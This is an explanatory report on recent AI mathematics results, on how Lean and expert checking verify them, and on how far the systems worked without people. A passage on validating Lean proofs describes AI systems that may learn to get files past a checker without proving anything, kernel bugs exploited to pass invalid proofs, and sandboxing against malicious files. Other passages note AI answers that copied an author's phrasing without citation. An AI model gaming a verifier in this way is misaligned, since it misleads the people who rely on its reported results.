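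Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. *From Solvers to Research* cautions that this total combines the results of four systems. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* puts the best individual result at six or seven problems. The October figures, which compare the two rounds, imply scores of seven for ProofCouncil (the harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus) and five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

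Slightly weaker models had already failed to solve the problems behind these scores. In April the contributors had tried their questions on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and other versions of GPT-5.5, with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the final ten.

The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. A question about random heat flow had taken its three authors four to five weeks, and one system solved it with a new method that impressed the referees. Larry Guth had spent a third of his working time for about two weeks on a question about stretching four-dimensional boxes, and no system made substantial progress on it.

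Abouzaid and colleagues also found that the systems often worked out routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Three systems solved a problem by Richard Schwartz about a variant of the paper Möbius band, but all three adapted Schwartz's published proof of a similar theorem. Several answers to that problem copied phrases and labels from his paper without citing it, which the organizers would have treated as plagiarism in a human submission.

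Referees still disagreed about some answers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the June reports to build a test for automatic proof checkers and kept only the answers on which the referees agreed. It also left out all of one system's proofs because they contained so many errors.

For the third round, in October, the organizers chose problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages and took points off for wrong answers. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36. Each problem was answered correctly by at least one system, but referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers.

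## What Lean checking and expert checking each establish

Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the Lean check on AxiomProver's proofs, but rechecking Aletheia's or OpenAI's First Proof answers requires another specialist willing to read them.

### Running a Lean check

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, sets out a series of increasingly strict checks. How many of them a reader needs depends on whether the proof's author might only make honest mistakes or might deliberately exploit weaknesses in Lean itself. The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible, because a system trained to get files past a checker may learn to do so without proving anything.

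The first step is to compile the files with `lake build`, using the version of Lean they were written for, which is 4.26.0 for the Chen–Gendron proof. One outsider failed to install that version on FreeBSD but worked around the problem using GitHub's cloud machines, according to wal.sh's *Lean 4.26.0 on FreeBSD 15.0-RELEASE*. Larger projects can need more powerful computers. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only on a borrowed one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he recounts in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his Xena blog.

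A successful build without warnings rules out a `sorry` in the file itself, but one may still be hiding in another file that the proof uses. To find out, one adds a line at the end of `solution.lean`:

```lean
#print axioms main_theorem
```

Lean then lists every axiom the theorem depends on. An ordinary proof depends on at most `propext` (statements that imply each other are equal), `Classical.choice` (one can pick an element from anything that is not empty) and `Quot.sound` (objects declared equivalent become equal in the quotient). `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing, and `Lean.trustCompiler` means that the proof relies on the output of compiled code, which the kernel does not check. Any other axiom in the list is an assumption that somebody added.

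The theorem in `solution.lean` might still be easier than the one in `problem.lean`. Axiom's checking service, AXLE, compares them with one command:

```
axle verify-proof problem.lean solution.lean --environment lean-4.26.0
```

The comparison includes definitions, so a solution cannot pass by changing what a symbol means. AXLE runs in the cloud, so the reader can skip the installation. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, the manual page for this command, warns that AXLE relies on the Lean environment to behave correctly, and that a sufficiently creative adversary could make an invalid proof look valid. For untrusted code, it recommends slower tools that run each proof in isolation.

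One such tool is Comparator, which the organisation behind Lean developed for a series of AI mathematics competitions. It builds the solution in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that should keep malicious code from doing damage. Outside the sandbox, it then compares the statements, checks the axioms and runs the proof through the kernel again. A reader can also check the proof with nanoda, a second, separately written kernel. Lean's *Comparator* states that the solution should not be compiled on the same machine beforehand, because a malicious file could alter the statement it is supposed to prove. A reader who distrusts the file should therefore run Comparator without doing an ordinary build first.

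Axiom has made this easier since February. The repository for its May paper, *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*, has a ready-made Comparator command for each of the paper's six conjectures.

Comparator is designed for a statement that the reader wrote or has reason to trust. AxiomProver writes its own statements, so somebody still has to compare them with the conjectures.

### Errors in the kernel

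The kernel can also have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. It contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a bug in the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reported the cause three days later and a fix followed one hour after that, according to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The exploit worked even under Comparator, according to the release notes in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The nanoda kernel did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. Testing with AI then exposed three more soundness problems, which the developers fixed in September, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

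Axiom's February proofs all predate these fixes. The risk to them is small, because the July exploit required a program built to make the kernel accept an invalid proof, and each of the four papers also contains a proof that people can read. The simplest precaution is to recheck the files with a newer version, as Chen and colleagues have done for the Fel proof.

### Reading the formal statement

No tool can do the last step, reading the formal statement. In Buzzard's example, somebody writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean but forgets to exclude zero. The statement compiles but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does no harm, since nobody can prove the statement. The dangerous mistakes turn a hard theorem into an easier one that is still true.

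This could happen in several places in the Chen–Gendron identity, Nₖ(n) = Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n). Because Lean's division rounds down, a correct translation of the rounded fractions in Fₖ adds a half before dividing, as in `(2 * a * b + k) / (2 * k)`. If someone instead wrote `a * b / k + 1 / 2`, Lean would evaluate `1 / 2` as 0 and round every fraction down. For k = 11 and n = 2, the right side of the identity would then be 2 and the left side 1, so the statement would be false and the kernel would reject any proof of it.

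Subtraction needs a different check. If the difference on the right stayed in the natural numbers, it would be 0 whenever Fₖ(n + 1) was smaller than Fₖ(n), and the theorem would be weaker than it seems. Fₖ(n + 1) is never smaller, because increasing a cannot decrease the rounded value of ab/k. Moving the subtraction to the integers means that readers don't have to notice this to trust the statement.

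The hypotheses also need checking. A hypothesis that the proof never uses, like the assumption here that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k, is harmless. Contradictory hypotheses are much worse, because they let Lean accept a proof of any conclusion, even 0 = 1. For example, if the file had kept that assumption but required k to be even instead of odd, no numbers would have satisfied all the conditions, since one of n and n + 1 is always even and would share the factor 2 with k. A quick safeguard is to find one example that meets every hypothesis, such as k = 5 and n = 2 for the real theorem.

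A file's imports give a rough idea of how much mathematics it contains. In Nguyễn's thread, Adam Topaz tested Axiom's repository for the Chen–Gendron paper by mistake and found that the proof needs only seven Mathlib modules. Four concern finite sums, the ordering of the integers, remainders and intervals. The other three automate routine steps, including `Zify`, which converts statements about natural numbers into statements about integers. None of the seven is about Jacobi symbols or Riemann surfaces, which fits with Axiom having formalized only the counting identity.

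Mathlib already has most of the concepts in Axiom's February statements, so a mathematician who knows Lean can read them fairly quickly. That is no longer true of all AI mathematics. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture currently needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. Axiom's later formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a classification, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false.

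AI systems still often make mistakes when translating theorems and proofs into Lean. In *AIProver*, Ganesh (2026) measured how often their Lean code both compiles and is semantically correct. The coding agent Claude Code succeeded on 41.9% of the test problems and Codex on 34.1%. With Ganesh's tool, they succeeded on 79.8% and 62.4%. Ganesh did not test AxiomProver, and no comparable figure for it seems to be public.

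### Partial checks and known answers

Even a faithful Lean statement may cover only part of a paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers and never claimed that it covered these main theorems.

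Authors can prevent this misunderstanding by labelling each result. *Hilbert functions over the exterior algebra and f-vectors in higher rank III* (2026) marks every theorem in the margin to show whether it has a full Lean proof, a Lean proof that assumes an earlier result, a Lean proof of only a special case or the combinatorial core, or no Lean proof. Axiom Math now uses similar labels in its announcements, such as "assuming existing literature" or "conditional on two stated literature inputs".

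The February abstracts are less consistent about what was formalized. In one, Chen and colleagues write that the theorem about almost all primes is fully formalized, and they list its consequences separately. In the dead-ends abstract, they call "the argument" fully formalized shortly after giving the density in base 10, although they computed the density outside Lean.

When a problem asks for an answer, as the dead-ends problem does, neither AXLE nor Comparator can detect whether the solver has merely restated the question. Lean's example is a problem that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. A solver could define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove in one step that the two are equivalent. A person or another program therefore has to check every such answer. These tools also cannot check whether a result is new, and a number theorist had to point out that Mirsky had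 already obtained the dead-ends result.

### What expert readers add and what they cost

Aletheia's verifier mainly selects proofs for experts to check, since most of the Erdős answers it passed were wrong. Unlike Lean, the experts who then read them can recognise old theorems and notice when a question does not mean what its author intended, as with the Erdős problem that Erdős himself had misstated. They can also rescue a proof that Lean would have rejected, as they did when Aletheia cited a nonexistent theorem for problem 652.

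Expert checking takes time, and the experts have little to spare. Aletheia produced its Erdős answers in a week in December, but the team was still checking them and searching the literature in late January. Experts also make mistakes under time pressure. After the deadline, DeepMind reversed its verdict on three of Aletheia's twelve First Proof answers. The team had rejected two that turned out to be right and accepted one that turned out to be inadequate. OpenAI withdrew its proof of problem 2 after outsiders looked at it.

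If one reader points to a false step in a proof, the others can check it, and that usually settles the matter. In the dispute over First Proof problem 8, nobody claimed to have found a false step. The five-to-two vote measures how much detail each reader expected, not the probability that the proof is correct. A majority vote doesn't fill in the missing steps, so to end such a dispute, somebody has to write them out, in prose or in Lean.

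Published proofs contain errors too. In October 2026 Axiom Math announced that its engineers had found counterexamples to an assertion in a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem while translating the proof into Lean. The theorem is a step in the classification of finite simple groups, which still stands because other proofs of the theorem remain valid. A sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which had Lean code. Readers can easily miss such errors, but a faithful Lean version of a proof cannot contain them.

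### The groups compared

| Result | What the check covered | Who or what checked it | How much of the claim this is | Can an outsider repeat it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AxiomProver, Chen–Gendron | Counting identity | Lean kernel | The core of the conjecture's proof, none of the geometry | Yes |
| AxiomProver, Fel | Fel's formula | Lean kernel, journal referees | All of it, given the known link between the Hilbert numerator and syzygies | Yes |
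| AxiomProver, dead ends | Density formula for every base | Lean kernel | All except the numerical values | Yes |
| AxiomProver, primes | Bound on the exceptions | Lean kernel | The main theorem, not its consequences for class groups | Yes |
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | Prose proofs | Language model, then mathematicians | All of each proof | By rereading; 1051 also in Lean |
| Aletheia, eigenweights | Prose calculation | Language model, then mathematicians close to the project | All of it | By rereading |
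| Aletheia with Lee and Seo, independent sets | Final proof of the second theorem | Lean kernel | Both lower bounds | Yes, with the Lean code |
| Aletheia, First Proof | Six prose answers | Language model, then two to seven experts each | All of each answer | By rereading |
| OpenAI's internal model, First Proof | Five prose answers | OpenAI's staff and unnamed experts | All of each answer | By rereading |
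| GPT-5.2 Pro, Erdős problems 728 and 397 | Lean proofs by Aristotle | Lean kernel | All of each solution | Yes |

The Fel proof is also available outside Axiom's own repository. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an archive of formal mathematics that AI systems maintain, lists it among the archive's imported projects.

In several rows, such as those for problems 728 and 1051, one system found the argument and another system or a person wrote the Lean proof. The kernel then checks the Lean proof, not the draft it came from. Aristotle or a human translator may have repaired a faulty step while formalizing the draft, so a successful formalization shows that the theorem is true but not that the first system's proof was right. Lee and Seo's paper is the clearest example, because people had replaced much of Aletheia's sketch before Aristotle started.

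The people who wrote the prose proof know what the theorem should mean and can compare that meaning with the Lean statement, while Lean's kernel checks the details.

### Journal acceptance

In May 2026 Axiom told Axios that five leading journals had accepted papers with proofs from AxiomProver. More were under review, and the company had posted eight preprints in all. The article names neither the papers nor the journals, but other sources identify some of them:

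- **Fel's conjecture** appeared in volume 224 of the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*, in 2026, as Chen and colleagues record. It is almost certainly one of the five.
- **The theorem about primes** has a journal version, to which Axiom's blog post links. Whether the journal had accepted it by May is unclear.
- **The Chen–Gendron paper** may be another. Backlist's *AxiomProver-generated math papers accepted by peer-reviewed journals* describes the five as covering algebraic geometry, representation theory, number theory and combinatorics, and this is the only February paper that fits the first of these fields.
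- **The dead-ends paper** is not among them, because Axiom decided against submitting it once Mirsky's result had come to light.

So at most three of the five can be February papers. One of the others is the May paper on partition polynomials, which the *Annals of the Academy of Romanian Scientists* accepted, according to traeai's *Annals of Acad. Rom. Sci*. "Leading" seems too strong a word for that journal, though not for the one that published the Fel paper.

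For Fel's conjecture, the Lean kernel had already verified the proof, which left the referees to judge whether the result was new, interesting and clearly explained. A referee for the Chen–Gendron paper would also have to check the geometry and part of the number theory, which have no Lean proof.

Peer review would matter most for Aletheia's eigenweights paper, because it has no Lean proof and its first readers were close to the project. Feng had submitted it to a journal by February, but no acceptance seems to have been announced since. Of the Erdős results, the generalization of problem 1051 is the most natural candidate for journal publication, but it seems to be public only as a preprint.

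## How much the systems did without people

A finished proof contains no record of who contributed what, so neither Lean's kernel nor a journal referee can confirm that a system worked alone. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies and users themselves. Their accounts are easier to compare if one splits the work on a result into eight steps:

- choosing the problem
- stating it precisely
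- supplying ideas or hints, such as a useful lemma
- steering the run, for example by asking for a revised proof
- selecting which output to publish
- checking the proof
- searching the literature for earlier solutions
- writing the paper

The first four steps come before or during the run. "None" in this table means that the people involved report none.

| Result | Choosing | Stating | Ideas or hints | Steering |
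| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AxiomProver, Chen–Gendron | Dawei Chen and Ken Ono | People | None in the discovery run; the Lean task contained the identity from that run | None in the Lean run; undisclosed for the discovery run |
| AxiomProver, Fel | Axiom's staff | People, with all definitions | None | None |
| AxiomProver, dead ends | Axiom's staff | People, without the answer | None | None |
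| AxiomProver, primes | Axiom's staff | People, with the bound to prove | None in the main run | None in the main run |
| Aletheia, eigenweights | Mathematicians, from their own research | People, as three questions | None | People asked the next question after each correct answer |
| Aletheia, Erdős 1051 | No selection: Aletheia ran on every problem marked open | Bloom's website | None | None |
| GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Erdős 728 | Barreto and Price | Bloom's website, then forum participants | None | Barreto asked for a proof of a second version |
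| Aletheia, First Proof | The organizers | The organizers | None | None |
| OpenAI's internal model, First Proof | The organizers | The organizers | Staff suggested strategies to retry; how often is undisclosed | Staff asked for clearer or fuller proofs |

In the first row, Axiom's statement that nobody helped AxiomProver covers only the Lean run. Chen and colleagues say that in the discovery run, which produced the main idea, they withheld the geometry, any reference to Chen and Gendron's paper, and any hint about methods. They call that discovery autonomous too, but they do not describe the run itself.

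For Erdős problem 728, people had to settle what the question meant. The proof Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January answered one reading of the problem's vague statement. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, forum participants then agreed on the intended reading and classed the proof as a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. The response was yes, and Aristotle produced the formal proof on 6 January. Some participants thought this second attempt relied on a person's mathematical observation, which would have made it a collaboration. Barreto explained that it did not, and Terence Tao vouched that the result was autonomous.

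The other four steps usually come after the system has produced a proof:

| Result | Selecting | Checking | Literature search | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AxiomProver, Chen–Gendron | Undisclosed | Lean for the identity, people for the rest | Undisclosed | People |
| AxiomProver, Fel | Undisclosed | Lean | Undisclosed | People |
| AxiomProver, dead ends | Undisclosed | Lean | People, who missed Mirsky's result | People |
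| AxiomProver, primes | Undisclosed | Lean | People | People |
| Aletheia, eigenweights | Undisclosed | Aletheia's verifier, then mathematicians | Undisclosed | Tony Feng |
| Aletheia, Erdős 1051 | People, who preferred a proof from a later run | Aletheia's verifier, mathematicians, later Lean | People | People |
| GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Erdős 728 | Undisclosed | Lean | Forum participants | One person with ChatGPT |
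| Aletheia, First Proof | People, from two runs | Gemini, then experts | Not needed | Gemini, with a fixed prompt |
| OpenAI's internal model, First Proof | People, from "a few attempts" for some problems | ChatGPT, staff and unnamed experts | Not needed | The model and ChatGPT |

People had the least to do in Aletheia's First Proof run once it had started, because even the write-up was automatic. Axiom's and DeepMind's papers have human authors by policy. ChatGPT drafted a large share of the write-up of problem 728, and its author, Nat Sothanaphan, checked the mathematics by hand and rewrote much of the text.

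### DeepMind's scale

Feng and colleagues propose a much coarser description, modelled on the standard levels for self-driving cars. It rates autonomy and mathematical significance separately, because a system can solve a trivial problem entirely alone. There are three levels of autonomy:

- **H, primarily human:** people produced the core mathematics, and the AI's part, if any, was minor.
- **C, collaboration:** people and AI both made essential contributions.
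- **A, essentially autonomous:** AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

Significance runs from 0 to 4. DeepMind rated its own results as follows:

| Significance | H | C | A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: negligible novelty, suitable for an Olympiad or a PhD exercise | | | Erdős 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1: new, but not enough for a research paper | | | Erdős 1051 |
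| 2: publishable in a reputable research journal | Arithmetic volumes; robust Markov decision processes | Independent sets; generalization of Erdős 1051 | Eigenweights |
| 3: major advance, at the level of the top five general mathematics journals | | | |
| 4: landmark breakthrough, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | | | |

Level 2 covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, from minor papers to very influential ones. Feng and colleagues therefore warn that an A2 rating does not show that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians. When they wrote, they knew of no autonomous result close to level 3.

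Some of the ratings are debatable. Feng and colleagues rate problem 935 A0 in their text but leave it out of their summary table. They exclude problem 397 because its solution was already in the literature, and the same reasoning should exclude 935, which Wouter van Doorn had solved first. They rate the paper on Markov decision processes H partly because its human authors could have supplied the AI's part themselves, but none of those authors had found a bound as good as Aletheia's.

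Level A does not depend on who chose the problem, how many attempts failed or who picked the successful one. Posing a question does not count as essential intervention, so the eigenweights paper is at level A even though mathematicians posed all three of its questions. If Axiom's account of its runs is accurate, all four of its February results would also be at level A by this standard.

To record more detail, Feng and colleagues propose "human–AI interaction cards". A card lists, in order, what people asked or did and what the AI returned, with a link to the original prompts and outputs. The card for the generalization of problem 1051 has five entries, and they alternate between people and AI, which shows why the paper is at level C. In one entry, people asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". In the next, Gemini Deep Think proposed one and supported it with heuristic arguments.

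A card is only a summary, so the prompts and outputs themselves are better evidence. Feng and colleagues suggest that anyone who reports a C or A result publish at least those that contain the AI's essential ideas. They describe the interactions in their work as clean enough for cards, but in a later experiment they found the exchange behind this paper "too messy to replicate exactly".

Axiom's Chen–Gendron paper does not meet that standard because its list of files covers the Lean run but not the discovery run, where the essential idea appeared. OpenAI's First Proof appendix does not meet it either, because its sample prompts only simulate the real ones.

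### What "fully autonomous" means for AxiomProver

Chen and colleagues write that AxiomProver ran "fully autonomously" on the Chen–Gendron identity, and that "no human assistance was provided" for the theorem about primes. Nothing public contradicts either statement, but both describe what happened after people had prepared the task.

Human preparation affected AxiomProver's chance of success. Chen and colleagues chose both Fel's conjecture and the dead-ends problem because they expected Mathlib to be sufficient. For Fel's conjecture, they also gathered the definitions, which Fel had introduced over several papers, into one self-contained statement. AxiomProver did not have to select the relevant definitions or judge whether the question was worth asking.

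A problem statement can also hint at the proof method. The theorem about primes includes the range of Bernoulli numbers and a bound of CX/(log X)^(2α) on the number of exceptions. The standard counting argument yields exactly that bound, so whoever wrote the statement probably had that argument in mind, and an expert could guess the method from the bound. In the dead-ends problem, by contrast, people withheld the formula.

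People also had to turn the Lean files into explanations. In the paper about primes, Chen and colleagues describe digesting the formal script, reconstructing its ideas and deciding which routine details to omit. This work wasn't needed to establish the theorem, but other mathematicians can learn much more from the paper than from 3,500 lines of code.

The Chen–Gendron paper calls the experiment a proof of principle for a way of working in which a mathematician poses a conjecture and AI helps to retrieve known results, reformulate the problem and formally verify parts of the proof. This describes the February work better than "fully autonomous" does, although "helps" understates the role of a system that found the key step.

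### Failed problems and repeated attempts

DeepMind reported that Aletheia tried 700 Erdős problems in its December run and produced four new answers. Axiom published four papers in February but did not report how many problems AxiomProver had tried.

Suppose a company announces that its system solved four problems. If the system tried five, its success rate is 80%, and someone with ten similar problems could expect it to solve about eight. If it tried 400, the rate is 1%, and it would probably solve none of the ten, even though the four proofs would be just as valid.

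The number of attempts at each problem matters for the same reason. If a system has a 10% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, then its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Repeated attempts are especially convenient with Lean because the kernel rejects failed proofs and nobody has to read them. When proofs are written in prose, someone has to identify the correct one. Even a second attempt helped in Aletheia's First Proof run, where one version solved four problems, the other solved five, and together they solved six.

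Axiom certainly ran AxiomProver more than once on the theorem about primes. Chen and colleagues, to their credit, mention the experiments beyond the main run, but they do not say how many runs there were. Axiom did report its results on all 12 Putnam problems, so the total is known there.

DeepMind's figures also have gaps. Feng and colleagues do not say how many problems were in the wider benchmarking effort that led to the eigenweights and independent-sets papers. OpenAI released its attempts at all ten First Proof problems, but this does not show how many tries it made. There seems to be no complete count of the users' failed attempts for the January Erdős solutions.

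Even if Axiom published the number of problems it tried, that number would not be directly comparable to DeepMind's 700. DeepMind tried every problem marked open, while Axiom looked for problems that suited its system. For the count to be useful, Axiom would also need to explain how it chose problems and when it gave up on one.

### What critics want companies to disclose

Daniel Spielman, one of the First Proof organizers, objected that almost all papers about people using language models came from the companies that make them and read like "a bit of an advertisement" (Howlett 2026, *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI*). Howlett also writes that one of Axiom's proofs "turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result". This presumably refers to the dead-ends paper, and it goes further than the evidence. The people at Axiom overlooked Mirsky's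 theorem, but nothing public shows that AxiomProver copied a proof from the literature. A log of the run might show whether it did. DeepMind searched Aletheia's logs for signs of copying, but Axiom's paper lists only the input files and the finished Lean files.

OpenAI received sharper criticism for its hints. Silicon Reckoner, the blog of the mathematician Michael Harris, called them "strictly against the rules" of First Proof. OpenAI had disclosed the hints itself. In its report, it calls the work "a fast sprint" and says it hoped to discuss a more rigorous evaluation with the organizers. Feng and colleagues, who work for a competitor, accept OpenAI's five remaining solutions as correct but note the "undisclosed human guidance" behind them. They also report that two researchers at the software company Cursor presented an autonomous solution to problem 6. So AI could solve that problem without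 human hints, though this does not show whether OpenAI's model needed them.

Tamara Kolda, another organizer, is more concerned about sources. She writes on Silicon Reckoner that she suspected the method was already published only because two AI answers to her problem were similar, and that she then had to find the paper herself. She also argues that a mathematician's main role is judgment, above all deciding which questions to ask. On that view, a system that solves problems people have selected does only part of a mathematician's work, however little help it gets.

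Feng and colleagues point out that mathematicians, like companies, can gain publicity by overstating what AI contributed to their papers. Independent tests avoid much of this problem. In the second round of First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues ran the systems themselves, so they knew how many problems each had tried and that nobody had helped. Such tests cannot cover a company's own research, where outsiders still depend on what the company chooses to publish. Mathematicians have since taken up the wider question of disclosure. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) cites *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, which an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study released on 29 September.

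### Axiom's later papers

By September, Axiom's collaborators were describing some of their work as "human-AI collaboration". *Rogers–Ramanujan identities from the geometry of Xᵃ = Yᵇ* (2026), which uses that phrase, completes the proof of a conjecture for which two earlier papers had given evidence. People and AxiomProver searched the literature, ran numerical experiments, and proposed and rejected many strategies before they found the proof. The authors "set the direction and made the mathematical judgments" at every stage. On DeepMind's scale this would probably be level C, one level less autonomous than the February results.

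In February, Axiom was testing what AxiomProver could do with a self-contained problem and no help. In September, the aim was to prove a particular conjecture, and there was no reason to keep people out of the work. Their involvement does not mean that the system had become less capable.

In the October papers, people and AI divided the work in two other ways. For *Ternary polynomial relations and periods of cusp forms* (2026), people and AxiomProver developed even the Lean code together, and both people and AI audited it. For *Local Factors in the BSD Conjecture* (2026), people proved every theorem and lemma and wrote the original manuscript. AxiomProver then translated the results into Lean, with 21 formal statements to prove, and ChatGPT helped with the final editing. A declaration in the paper lists who did each part. The paper's mathematics is at level H by DeepMind's definitions, although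 AxiomProver formalized every theorem and lemma, which it had not done for the Chen–Gendron paper.

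## Whether the problems were open and how hard they were

"Unsolved" can mean that no answer existed, that people had forgotten the answer, that few people had tried the problem, or that the proof is hard to find. A problem may fit only one of these descriptions. The dead-ends problem had a forgotten answer. The theorem about partially regular primes was new because nobody seems to have asked the question.

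### How to judge openness and difficulty

Whether an existing answer is found depends partly on who searches the literature. Chen and colleagues thank Steven Miller and Scott Kominers, who have both worked on digit walks, for comments on an earlier version of the dead-ends paper, but Kannan Soundararajan, a number theorist, told them about Mirsky's theorem. Ken Ribet, who completed the Herbrand–Ribet theorem on Bernoulli numbers and class groups, gave them comments on the theorem about primes. No earlier proof of that theorem, Fel's conjecture or the Chen–Gendron conjecture seems to have surfaced in the ten months since February.

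A problem's age is weak evidence of how many people tried to solve it, because a question can sit in a paper for decades without attracting a reader. Named attempts are better evidence, especially by people who had solved similar problems. For some Erdős problems, the prize is also evidence. According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős offered token sums of $10 or $25 for some solutions and thousands of dollars for those he considered important or difficult.

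Citations measure attention to a paper rather than work on a particular conjecture in it. Fel proposed the formula for Kₚ in the third section of a paper mainly about how many gap sums are algebraically independent, so someone could cite the paper without having thought about the formula.

Difficulty is the hardest of these to judge. In Nguyễn's thread, Timothy Chow argued that one usually cannot tell how hard a problem is until many people have tried it. Some problems look easy but nobody can solve them, while others stay open for years and then turn out to have a short solution. Once people see a short solution, they tend to say the problem was never hard. Chow calls this the "egg of Columbus" effect, after the story in which Columbus stands an egg on end by cracking its shell and everyone then finds the trick obvious. A specialist's opinion of a problem's difficulty is therefore most useful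 if the specialist formed it before seeing the proof.

### Who had cited the two conjectures

In the same thread, Thomas Browning looked up Fel's paper on Google Scholar and found six citations, five in papers that Fel wrote alone and one by Axiom. There were at least seven. Axiom's preprint cites the paper, and so do Amdeberhan and colleagues, who include Fel and Ken Ono, but Browning's count can include only one of these two citations.

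The correction does not change Chow's point that it is not clear anyone except Fel had worked on the conjecture before Axiom did. All the known citations come from Fel, his co-authors or Axiom. Fel did keep using this line of work. For example, his 2024 paper *Wilf's question in numerical semigroups S_3 revisited and inequalities for rescaled genera* uses identities for syzygy degrees to give a short proof about semigroups with three generators.

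Little is recorded about the paper by Chen and Gendron either. The mathematical index MaRDI, which is incomplete, lists one related item. It files the paper only under the geometry of curves and Riemann surfaces, so a number theorist browsing by subject would not have come across the paper's counting conjecture.

### The results compared

The next table applies these criteria to the main results. "By 1996" means that Erdős posed the question before he died that year. The table gives no citation counts for his questions because he spread them over so many papers that a citation rarely shows which question prompted it.

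| Result | Posed | Earlier answer | Who had worked on it | What the proof needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AxiomProver, Chen–Gendron | 2021 | None known | Chen and Gendron; one related item in MaRDI | A new reformulation and nineteenth-century lemmas |
| AxiomProver, Fel | 2020 | None known | Fel; at least seven citations, all by Fel, Fel's co-authors or Axiom | One substitution and standard series |
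| AxiomProver, dead ends | 2026, prompted by a 2024 paper | Mirsky, 1947 | Miller and colleagues, using a random model | Standard inclusion–exclusion and sieving |
| AxiomProver, primes | 2026 | None known | Nobody known | A standard count of prime factors |
| Aletheia, eigenweights | During its authors' recent research | None known | Three specialists, who had solved special cases | Known tools from a field these specialists did not know well |
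| Aletheia with Lee and Seo, independent sets | During recent research | Only for equal weights | Lee and Seo, and the authors of the equal-weight case | A new strategy from Aletheia, which people turned into a proof |
| Aletheia, Erdős 1051 | 1980 | None found | Unclear | A short argument about irrational sums |
| Aletheia, Erdős 652, 654 and 1040 | By 1996 | None found | Unclear | A known theorem or a small construction |
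| GPT-5.2 Pro, Erdős 728 | By 1996 | None found | Erdős and Pomerance, on similar questions | A variation on their method |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Erdős 281 | By 1996 | Yes, with a different proof | The author of that proof | A new argument |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Erdős 397 | By 1996 | Nearly the same contest question, 2012 | Contest students | An explicit formula |
| First Proof, Aletheia's six answers and OpenAI's five | Shortly before the test | Yes, but unpublished | The authors of the questions | Roughly five pages or less in the human versions |

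The best-documented failed attempts were on the Chen–Gendron conjecture, Fel's conjecture and the eigenweights. In each case, the people who posed the question wanted the answer for their own work and solved special cases, but could not solve the whole problem. They were few, though, and worked mostly in one field. No problem in the table has a record of repeated failure by many specialists.

### How checking affects the choice of problem

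Axiom's four problems each ask for an identity, a density or a bound, and can be stated in Lean using whole numbers, primes, sums and polynomials. For three of them, people kept the more advanced mathematics, such as Riemann surfaces and syzygies, out of the Lean files. Choosing such problems is sensible for a Lean prover, but it favours questions that experts have already reduced to elementary terms.

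Erdős's questions suit systems that write prose. They are short, many have short answers, and most belong to number theory, combinatorics or graph theory, where Quanta Magazine reports that language models do best. They also vary widely in difficulty, so even a system with uneven abilities can solve a few. When people have to check the answers, a specialist can read a one-page solution quickly. Formal methods limit which problems can be used, and Google DeepMind's second run on the list covered only problems that already had a formal statement.

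The eigenweights calculation would have been a poor choice for AxiomProver in February, because stating the full result in Lean would have required formal definitions of the spaces in the volume formula. The final sum over fixed points is far more elementary, and Axiom could perhaps have formalized only that, as it did with the Chen–Gendron identity. Aletheia did not need formal definitions, but it did need competent readers. Its research results outside the Erdős list all began with mathematicians who already knew the question well enough to judge an answer, including those who wrote First Proof's lemmas.

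Axiom soon found a way around some of the gaps in Mathlib. In *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (2026), from March, people told AxiomProver in a separate file that it could assume the abc conjecture and one published proposition. The tau function gives the coefficients of the series

q · (1 − q)²⁴ · (1 − q²)²⁴ · (1 − q³)²⁴ · … = q − 24q² + 252q³ − 1472q⁴ + …

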